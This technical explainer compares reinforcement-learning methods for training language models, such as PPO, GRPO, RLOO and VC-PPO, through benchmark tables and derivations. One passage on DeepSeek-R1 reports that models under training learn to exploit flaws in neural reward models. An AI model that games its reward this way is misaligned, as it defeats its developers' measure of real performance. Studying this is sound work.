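One experiment varied $\lambda$ in PPO, using Llama and HH. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each step down, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but lets in more of the critic's errors, and here those errors outweighed the benefit. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to how certain a fine-tuned model already is. After the first token, their Llama model put about 60 per cent of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90 per cent on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.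 They argue that with so few realistic choices at each step, there isn't much noise worth removing. Clipping also hardly mattered, since it affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and turning it off gave a slight improvement if anything.

They then compared whole methods. "Vanilla policy gradient" is their name for token-level training with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, which multiplies each token by the return-to-go minus a learned value for the partial response. Their REINFORCE multiplies every token by the total reward minus the running mean of past rewards. GPT-4 judged the results on 1,000 test prompts, comparing each response with a reference summary for TL;DR or with the reply that people had preferred for HH. The numbers are the percentages of comparisons won:

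| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with running mean | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in this kind of training.

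On HH (Llama), however, most of the 32-point gap is between vanilla policy gradient and PPO, with vanilla policy gradient ahead by 20 points. Both methods treat each token as an action and use a critic, so treating the whole response as a single action cannot explain that difference. Clipping made little difference, so if the PPO runs used a lambda below 1, as is usual, lambda is the most likely cause.

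PPO's result on HH (Llama) also looks like a run that went wrong. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples per prompt. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and a reply of about a dozen words will often lose that comparison.

The cleanest test of treating a response as one action rather than many is REINFORCE against vanilla policy gradient, where the gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about two points. The results also look noisy because RLOO did 3.9 points better on HH (Pythia) with two responses than with four, although more samples should help. REINFORCE also differs from vanilla policy gradient in its baseline, using one running mean for all prompts instead of a learned value at each token. The result is still useful to anyone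 paying for the hardware, because a second large network brought no visible benefit over a running mean. It doesn't show that treating a response as one action improves learning, and the two estimators have the same expected gradient.

Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that text generation is a bandit problem because the environment is deterministic. This is correct for the objective, but determinism removes only the environment's noise. The model still samples its own tokens, and the chance of a good final score changes as it does so. An accurate critic could remove some of this sampling noise, but a 50-token reply may have too little of it for the benefit to outweigh the critic's errors.

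### PPO's collapse on long chains of thought

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of chain of thought before they answer, trying out ideas and checking them. At that length, a lambda of 0.95 is no longer a mild compromise, because the direct weight of a reward 8,000 tokens away is about $10^{-178}$.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its test scores dropped. It ended up solving 5.6 per cent of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

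Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses to the critic, starting with its initial weights. Developers often initialize the critic from the reward model, which has only learned to score finished responses and gives lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response grows, just because the text is more complete, and each rise counts as a better-than-expected result. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a steady rise of 0.01 per token adds about 0.2 to the advantage of every token except those near the end. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages, and they argue that this made the responses shrink.

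By the baseline proof, adding the same amount to the advantage of every candidate token at one position would not change the expected gradient, so the harm must come from differences between candidates. The end-of-text token is a plausible cause, because choosing it replaces the critic's low prediction with the actual reward. If the critic predicts −2 for an unfinished response and a wrong answer earns −1, stopping immediately appears to gain 1, while continuing gains only about 0.2.

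Yuan and colleagues remedied this by training the critic before the policy. They kept the policy fixed, sampled responses from it and trained the critic to predict the responses' final rewards. With the pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed, which is better evidence for their diagnosis than the correlation with position. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. They suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop at 150 steps.

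Yuan and colleagues also object to the lambda value of 0.95, which comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their total is very noisy. They doubt that the critic needs protection from noise when the only reward is a single final score. They therefore use separate lambdas, 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. They call the two repairs together Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

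The following AIME scores come from runs with a context of about 8,000 tokens. The ordinary PPO run also lacked the pretrained critic, so the difference between it and the others isn't due to lambda alone.

| Method | Lambda for the critic | Lambda for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
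| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |

With a context of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

The policy did worse at $\lambda = 1$ than at any lower value in the table, the opposite of what Ahmadian and colleagues found on short replies. Even $\lambda = 0.99$ gives a short credit horizon for these responses, since a reward 1,000 tokens away has a direct weight of about 0.004 per cent. In the best run, the final answer's reward therefore affected the training of early tokens almost entirely through the critic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic tolerates noise well because it is trained by regression on many rewards, whereas noise in the advantages hurts the policy directly.

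They also prove that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy's gradient through $\hat V(s_t)$, which acts as a baseline. When lambda is below 1, the critic's later predictions remain in the formula, and the gradient is biased if they are wrong. The good scores at lambda values of 0.95 and 0.99 depended on a decent critic.

### Two further repairs

A month later the same group took the idea further. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the pretrained critic with $\lambda = 1$ and made the policy's lambda depend on the length $l$ of the response:

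$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

The weights in GAE then add up to roughly 5 per cent of the response's length. A response of 400 tokens gets a lambda of 0.95, and one of 8,000 tokens gets 0.9975. The credit horizon therefore grows in proportion to the response's length. But for any long response, the direct weight of the reward at the first token is still only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the advantages of the opening tokens again depend on the critic.

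With this and several other changes, Qwen2.5-32B scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs peaked between 60 and 61. The paper compares this with 5 for ordinary PPO, 47 for DeepSeek's model trained with GRPO from the same base, and 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Removing one change at a time shows which ones mattered:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
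| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without the length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| Without a looser upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in a batch | 53 |
| Without an extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |

The three largest drops in score came from changes to the critic or to lambda. This fits the claim in *VAPO* that methods with a critic can ultimately outperform those without one if the critic is trained properly. But the ten-point lead over DAPO also reflects changes other than the critic. For example, removing the imitation loss, which has nothing to do with the critic, cut the lead by more than half.

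*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), by contrast, used plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, simple rule-based rewards and no drift penalty. Response length and test scores still grew during training. Its 32-billion-parameter model started from the same base as DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model. After a tenth as many training steps, it outscored DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, the mathematics test MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek has not released its training problems, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so the two models cannot have learned from identical data.

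At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the expected gradient. This would explain why plain PPO can train with a poor critic at $\lambda = 1$ but not at 0.95. *VAPO* describes the results of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as only comparable to those of GRPO and DAPO, but that is enough to show that token-level PPO need not break down on long responses.

### A critic that reads only the prompt

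*SPPO* (Sequence-Level PPO; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further than setting $\lambda = 1$ by dropping the critic's predictions for partial responses. Its critic reads only the prompt and estimates the probability that the model will solve the problem. The reward $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every token of the response gets the same advantage, $R - \hat V(x)$. SPPO keeps PPO's clipping, with a separate probability ratio for each token. Because the critic supplies the baseline, one response per prompt is enough.

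They trained two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled into smaller Qwen networks, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
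| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | not applicable | 58.56 |

SPPO scored highest overall, but only narrowly. On the 7B model, its whole lead over GRPO came from AIME 2024, where it scored 3.75 percentage points higher, or about one problem out of 30. It tied with GRPO on AIME 2025 and on AMC, an easier contest, and fell slightly behind on the other two tests.

The savings in compute are more convincing. SPPO reached its peak performance on the 7B model in about 22 hours on four H100 processors, and Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. Some of that speedup comes from the batch sizes. Both methods used 512 prompts per step, but GRPO generated 4,096 responses and SPPO 512. A GRPO run with 64 prompts per step would be a fairer comparison on speed, because it would also generate 512 responses. SPPO can also train a 7B policy with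 a 1.5B critic, which cut peak memory use from 91.5 to 78.7 per cent of what was available, compared with 85.7 per cent for GRPO.

The small critic works because its task is fairly easy and its predictions don't have to be very accurate. On 200 test prompts, the correlation between its predictions and the model's success rate over 64 attempts was 0.64. It predicted about 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved and about 0.8 for those the model almost always solved. On a problem the model can't solve, every response therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5. By the baseline proof, the effect of this on the gradient averages to zero, but it adds noise. A group of eight equally wrong responses would not add this noise, because each would get an advantage of exactly zero.

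### Does GRPO work because it is a bandit method?

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that GRPO succeeds because it implicitly treats a chain of reasoning as one action in a bandit problem, while PPO fails because it splits the chain into thousands of decisions. They say GAE is poor at carrying a sparse reward back to early tokens.

That description fits PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$. Their own PPO baseline used $\lambda = 1$, where the reward reaches the first token at full strength. The difference between its advantage and SPPO's is then

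$$\big(R - \hat V(s_t)\big) - \big(R - \hat V(x)\big) = \hat V(x) - \hat V(s_t)$$

which depends only on the prompt and the text before token $t$. By the baseline proof it has no effect on the expected gradient. Before clipping and repeated updates come in, SPPO and this version of PPO are trying to climb the same hill in the same direction, and a difference in results has to come from noise, from those later steps or from tuning.

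The evidence against the critic is also weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They plot its predictions along correct and incorrect responses and find that the curves separate only near the end, so the advantage in correct responses vanishes over the last tokens, which they call the "tail effect". A perfect critic's advantage would also vanish at the end, because the remaining tokens can't change the outcome once the answer is settled. The critic's failure to tell good reasoning from bad in the middle of a response is a weakness. But a critic that has learned nothing from the middle should keep predicting roughly the prompt's success rate, and PPO's advantage there would then be close to SPPO's.

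In an additional experiment, Wang and colleagues gave token-level PPO's critic the same loss function as SPPO's, and PPO still failed on the 1.5B model. This rules out the critic's loss function as the explanation, but other differences could still explain the failure. In the published run commands, for example, PPO's critic on that model had twice the learning rate of SPPO's. They also turned five standard control problems, such as balancing a pole or driving a car up a hill, into tasks with a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. PPO stayed near zero on some of the longest tasks, while SPPO learned them. Wang and colleagues report a discount factor of 1 for these runs but don't report lambda, and a lambda below 1 would seriously handicap PPO over 1,000 steps.

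A simpler explanation of GRPO's success is that it passes the final reward to every token without distortion from a faulty critic. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ does this too, so if the explanation is right, it should also be able to learn from long responses. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* shows that it can, as does the 7B baseline of Wang and colleagues, where PPO gained 3.95 points over the untrained model and GRPO gained 4.95. Both results are evidence against the view that splitting a response into tokens prevents PPO from learning from long responses.

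This reading doesn't explain every result. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ made the 1.5B model slightly worse, and nobody has established why. The results of Yuan and colleagues are a bigger problem. Their policy scored 12.5 points lower at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.99, and lower than GRPO, even though $\lambda = 1$ passes back the full final reward. Noise must therefore matter too, and a critic well trained on final rewards can apparently reduce it enough to justify some bias.

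In all the successful runs, the final reward reached either the policy or the critic at full strength. GRPO, RLOO, SPPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* applied it directly to the policy, while VC-PPO and VAPO used it to train the critic, whose estimates then guided the policy. VC-PPO and VAPO treat each token as an action and beat the group-based methods in their own comparisons, so learning from long responses doesn't require the bandit view. The bandit view takes little compute and avoids depending on a critic that is hard to train. A separate question is how much training would gain from better estimates of each step's value. VinePPO, for example, tackles this by sampling extra continuations instead of training a critic.

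## GRPO in DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. DeepSeek used it again for the much larger reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both papers compute a response's advantage using the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards. They differ in the source of those rewards and, at least as written, in the objective.

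For the 2024 model, DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model generated 64 responses to each question, of up to 1,024 tokens each, and a neural reward model scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. DeepSeek made only one update after each round of sampling, so every probability ratio was 1 and PPO's clipping had no effect. Apart from the drift penalty, the run was REINFORCE with rescaled advantages and each response's loss divided by its length.

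### One score per response or one per step

*DeepSeekMath* describes two versions of GRPO. Outcome supervision is the standard version, with one normalized score per response. Under process supervision, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. GRPO normalizes these scores using the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group, and each token then gets the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one:

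$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,:\, e_j \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

This formula gives a return-to-go, where $\tilde r_{i,j}$ is the normalized score of step $j$ in response $i$ and $e_j$ is the position of that step's last token.

If a group has two responses with three steps each, and the process reward model gives 1 to the four good steps and 0 to the two bad ones, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

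| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response A, advantages | +2.12 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| Response B, scores | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B, advantages | −2.12 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

If A ends in the right answer and B in a wrong one, outcome supervision gives every token of A an advantage of +1 and every token of B an advantage of −1. Process supervision lets the advantage vary by step, by summing the normalized rewards for the current step and those after it. B's first step still gets −2.12 despite its perfect score, because the later steps went badly. Step 2's reward no longer counts toward step 3's advantage, since the sum leaves out earlier steps.

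Process supervision also changes the training objective to a total of step scores, which may not match the chance of a right answer. Subtracting the mean from every step is no longer an ordinary baseline, because the total subtracted depends on how many steps the response turns out to have. If every step scores half a standard deviation above the mean, the first token gets an advantage of 5 in a ten-step response and 10 in a twenty-step response. The division by length offsets some of this.

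DeepSeek compared the two versions on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and process supervision did better on two benchmarks. It published training curves but no table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) also reports better results than outcome-only GRPO, with shorter responses. Its step signals come from the model being trained instead of a separate reward model.

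### R1's choice

Despite that result, DeepSeek went back to outcome rewards for R1. It first trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base model, without any example answers. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer or ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for following the required format. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

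DeepSeek gave up the finer signal of neural reward models on reasoning tasks mainly to avoid reward hacking, and credit assignment had little to do with the decision. It had found that in large training runs, the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, whether the reward model scores outcomes or steps. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of compute and complicates training. DeepSeek did use reward models for R1 on general requests such as creative writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking.

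DeepSeek also says it didn't use a critic because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response. On MATH, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ did considerably worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda = 1$ it came close to GRPO. This fits the view that a poor critic causes trouble mainly when $\lambda$ makes the policy depend on it.

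The printed objectives differ too. *DeepSeekMath* uses a probability ratio for each token and divides each response's sum by its length, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response and doesn't divide by length, which would fully match the bandit view. But *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a low clipping limit can cut off the gradients of many tokens. This suggests a ratio per token, so the formula may be shorthand for code that works differently.

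### A penalty with a one-token horizon

Both objectives subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.04 in the 2024 work and 0.001 in R1. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For whole responses it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

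An early token affects this sum in two ways. It contributes its own term, and it also influences which text comes next, and therefore how large the later terms are. The full gradient includes both effects:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \log \rho_s\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The inner sum is again a return-to-go, with drift in place of reward.

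GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence at each token, $1/\rho_t + \log \rho_t - 1$, directly to the loss, and automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed. Each token's penalty term therefore affects only the probabilities at that token's position, given the text before it. The reward affects the probabilities at every position, starting from the first token.

Suppose a response can open in two ways, and both the model and the reference model choose each opening half the time. The text after the first opening has drifted from the reference model by 4 units on average, and the text after the second by 1. The full gradient lowers the first opening's log-odds with a strength of $0.25 \times (4 - 1) = 0.75$, before multiplying by $\beta$. GRPO's penalty has exactly zero gradient on these log-odds because the opening probabilities already match. It can still move the later token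 probabilities back towards the reference model's, one token at a time, but it cannot make the model less likely to choose an opening that leads to drift.

The general result is due to Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. An unbiased estimate of a divergence does not usually give an unbiased gradient when a program differentiates it, because the divergence also depends on the weights through the sampling. They worked out three cases for a single action:

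- Differentiating the plain estimate, $\log \rho$, gives a gradient that averages to zero. It adds noise and no restraint at all.
- Differentiating GRPO's estimate gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$, which has the two models the wrong way round.
- Differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2$, which is a biased estimate of the divergence, gives the correct gradient.

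The second case follows in two lines. The derivative of $1/\rho + \log \rho - 1$ is $(1 - 1/\rho)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the part multiplied by 1 averages to zero. Averaging the rest over the current model's samples cancels the $\pi_\theta$ in the ratio:

$$-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$$

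The swap can matter a great deal. For example, the reference model might get a question right half the time, with a reward of 1 or 0, a $\beta$ of 0.04 and each response treated as one action. Wrong answers would then have a total probability of about 1 in 70 billion under the intended penalty and about 2 per cent under the swapped one, according to the formulas Tang and Munos give for the best policy under each. The swapped divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so the penalty is large if the policy makes any of the common ones very unlikely.

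Tang and Munos show that, for sequences, a token-by-token loss gives at best part of the full gradient, because it leaves out each token's effect on later drift. GRPO's gradient averages the swapped divergences at each token over text from the current model, while a swapped divergence for whole responses would average over text from the reference model. According to Tang and Munos, GRPO's gradient is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between the two models' responses.

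RLOO avoids both problems when it includes the penalty in the reward. The reward becomes $R - \beta \sum_t \log \rho_t$, so the penalty has the same horizon as the rest of the reward and its gradient is correct.

DeepSeek kept the penalty out of the reward in 2024 to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. By the time of R1, it also wanted to avoid penalizing length, which a penalty on total drift may do, and so stop responses from growing. If each token adds 0.01 to the drift, another 10,000 tokens add 100, which lowers the reward by 0.1 at R1's $\beta$ and by 4 at the earlier one. The short horizon was therefore partly deliberate. But DeepSeek justifies the formula by calling its estimate of the divergence unbiased, which is true of the estimate's value but not of its gradient.

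How much this matters depends on how far the model moves from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with $\beta = 0.001$, and GRPO's estimate and the correct gradient gave similar reward for the same amount of drift. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them, so the two started far apart. Training with GRPO's estimate made little progress there, while the correct token-level gradient did better and gradients for the whole sequence did better still. R1 was probably closer to the first case for most of its training, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

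Some later methods remove the problem by dropping the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that starts with mathematics, leaves it out to encourage exploration. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a program checks the answers, because the program, unlike a reward model, stays reliable on unfamiliar text.

### Is GRPO only filtered fine-tuning?

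*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is reinforcement learning mainly in name because of two assumptions. The first is that the state is just the sequence of tokens so far, so it only records past actions. The second is that a single reward arrives at the end and GRPO splits it evenly among the tokens. According to the paper, these assumptions together turn a sequential problem into a bandit problem, and GRPO into a kind of supervised fine-tuning.

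Their derivation starts from the 2024 objective. They remove the KL penalty and assume that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limit. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so it can move outside the sum over tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, all the correct responses to a question share one positive advantage and all the wrong ones share one negative advantage. The objective then splits into two sums:

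$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \frac{A^+}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} w_{i,t} \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} \frac{A^-}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} w_{i,t}\right]$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability ratio and $|y_i|$ the length of the response. The first sum makes correct responses more likely, as in fine-tuning on the model's own filtered samples, and the second makes wrong responses less likely.

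To test this, Samineni and colleagues built a method that gives correct and wrong responses fixed weights of equal size, 0.5, with opposite effects on their probabilities. It keeps GRPO's clipping and probability ratios, and leaves out groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with five responses per question, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

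| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct and wrong | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Filtered, correct only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

The version with both kinds of response scores within about two points of GRPO in three of the four columns, and two points is roughly the standard error for a test of 1,000 problems. In the fourth, GRPO leads by 5.5 points. The results were also close on larger models trained on GSM8K. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the filtered method scored 83.7, GRPO scored 82.4, and PPO, which doesn't give every token the same advantage, scored 81.9. On Qwen3-8B, the filtered method scored 91.5, GRPO 92.1 and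 PPO 91.8.

GSM8K is a weak test of the claim, though. Training on wrong responses alone did nearly as well as GRPO there, which suggests that these models could already solve most of the problems. The results table lists DeepSeek's model at 0.07 before training, but DeepSeek had measured 82.9 per cent for the same model on the same test. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably came from learning to give answers in a form the checker accepts, which almost any method can teach.

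The description of the reward is also inaccurate, because GRPO copies the advantage to every token instead of splitting it among them. Only the division by length, a separate and optional part of the loss, amounts to a split. With one undiscounted final reward, the return-to-go is the same at every token, so Samineni and colleagues' further objection that equal credit ignores it does not apply.

Giving every token equal credit is a choice of estimator, and defining the state as a list of past actions doesn't require it. PPO uses the same states and the same final reward to estimate a separate advantage for each token. This definition of the state also doesn't make the problem a bandit problem. The moves so far in a chess game determine the position, but chess is still a sequence of decisions.

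The algebra is mostly sound, but the result is REINFORCE with a baseline, which has multiplied the log-probability of each sampled response by a positive or negative number since 1992. With rewards of 1 and 0, a fixed baseline of 0.5 gives weights of +0.5 and −0.5. Training only on correct responses corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong ones to a baseline of 1.

By the baseline proof, if the samples are fresh and there is no division by length, all three filtered methods push in the same average direction on each question, towards a higher chance of a right answer. Leaving out the uniform groups changes only how much each question counts. The objective horizon is still the whole response, even if the method is called fine-tuning.

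On Countdown, the three filtered methods scored 65.89, 53.57 and 0.00 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the choice of estimator still mattered a great deal after filtering. When a model rarely succeeds, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly moves probability to other wrong answers, so the useful signal is weak compared with the noise. Repeated updates on the same batch may have made this worse.

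Part of the argument still holds. GRPO doesn't identify which tokens in a response earned the reward, and it learns only from responses the model can already produce. Samineni and colleagues suggest that it may therefore refine existing abilities without adding new ones. *DeepSeekMath* offers direct evidence for this, regardless of what the method is called. Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several responses, but not the chance that at least one of them was right.

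### Why responses grew longer

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek attributes this to the model learning to spend more time on reflection and alternative approaches, but Samineni and colleagues attribute it to equal credit for every token, and Liu and colleagues to the division by response length.

Because GRPO divides by response length, a wrong response with an advantage of −1 gives each token −0.005 if it is 200 tokens long and −0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages short wrong responses more strongly per token than long ones, and it also encourages short correct responses more strongly than long ones. This should make wrong answers longer and correct answers shorter, even if length has no effect on accuracy.

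Samineni and colleagues use the same mechanism. Their appendix derives the growth in response length from the smaller penalty per token in longer wrong responses, which exists only because the loss divides by length. If every token received the full −1, length would not reduce the penalty per token. Their experiments are also evidence against equal credit as the cause. Filtered training on correct responses alone also gives every token of a response equal credit, but its response lengths stayed roughly constant on Countdown. Under GRPO and the filtered method that includes wrong responses, wrong answers became much longer later in training.

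Liu and colleagues separated the two explanations fairly well by testing a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It keeps one shared advantage for all tokens but doesn't divide by length or by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with both methods. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter. Both methods give every token in a response equal credit, so equal credit cannot explain the difference. Removing the division by the standard deviation could also have affected the results, but the standard deviation is the same for every response to a question, so it cannot directly favour long responses over short ones.

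Responses also grew longer in some runs with PPO, whose textbook objective does not divide by response length. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source PPO implementations, including the one behind *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, and found that all five divided by it.

This explanation is less certain for R1-Zero, whose printed objective does not divide by length. If DeepSeek's code followed that formula, the growth in response length must have another cause. Keeping the KL penalty out of the reward also removed a possible constraint on length. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate, though a model may reflect more on harder questions. But longer responses seem to have helped somewhat. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 steps, response length and accuracy both jumped, and a bias towards long wrong answers would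 not by itself have raised accuracy.

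## Mathematics problems marked right or wrong

When a program marks mathematics answers 1 or 0, the share of correct responses in a group determines the advantage of each correct and each incorrect response.

Write $\hat p$ for that share, and keep $p$ for the model's true chance of solving the problem. The group's mean reward is $\hat p$, and the variance of its rewards is

$$\hat p\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat p)\,\hat p^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

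GRPO therefore gives correct responses $A^+$ and wrong ones $A^-$:

$$A^+ = \frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^- = \frac{-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

RLOO gives correct responses $\frac{G}{G-1}(1-\hat p)$ and wrong ones $-\frac{G}{G-1}\hat p$. For a group of 16, the values are:

| Correct out of 16 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong |
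|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.00 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.80 | −0.27 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.07 | −1.00 |

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives the GRPO values and describes the result as a contrast between right and wrong answers, weighted according to how often the model succeeds. Training mainly reinforces the rare successes on a hard problem and penalizes the rare failures on an easy one. RLOO does the same, since the ratio between the two advantages in the first row is 15 to 1 for both methods. This weighting comes from subtracting the mean, while dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the whole group.

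The rescaling changes how much influence each prompt has, relative to the others, on the weights they share. Under RLOO, the positive advantages add up to 1 in the group with one success and to 4.27 in the group with eight. Under GRPO they add up to 3.87 and 8, so the hard problem has more influence relative to the half-solved one than it does under RLOO.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The chance of this is

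$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Model's chance of success | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and so have no effect beyond the drift penalty, if there is one. These groups waste computing time, but they don't bias the gradient under RLOO, because the other 15 per cent contribute enough to make the average over all groups correct.

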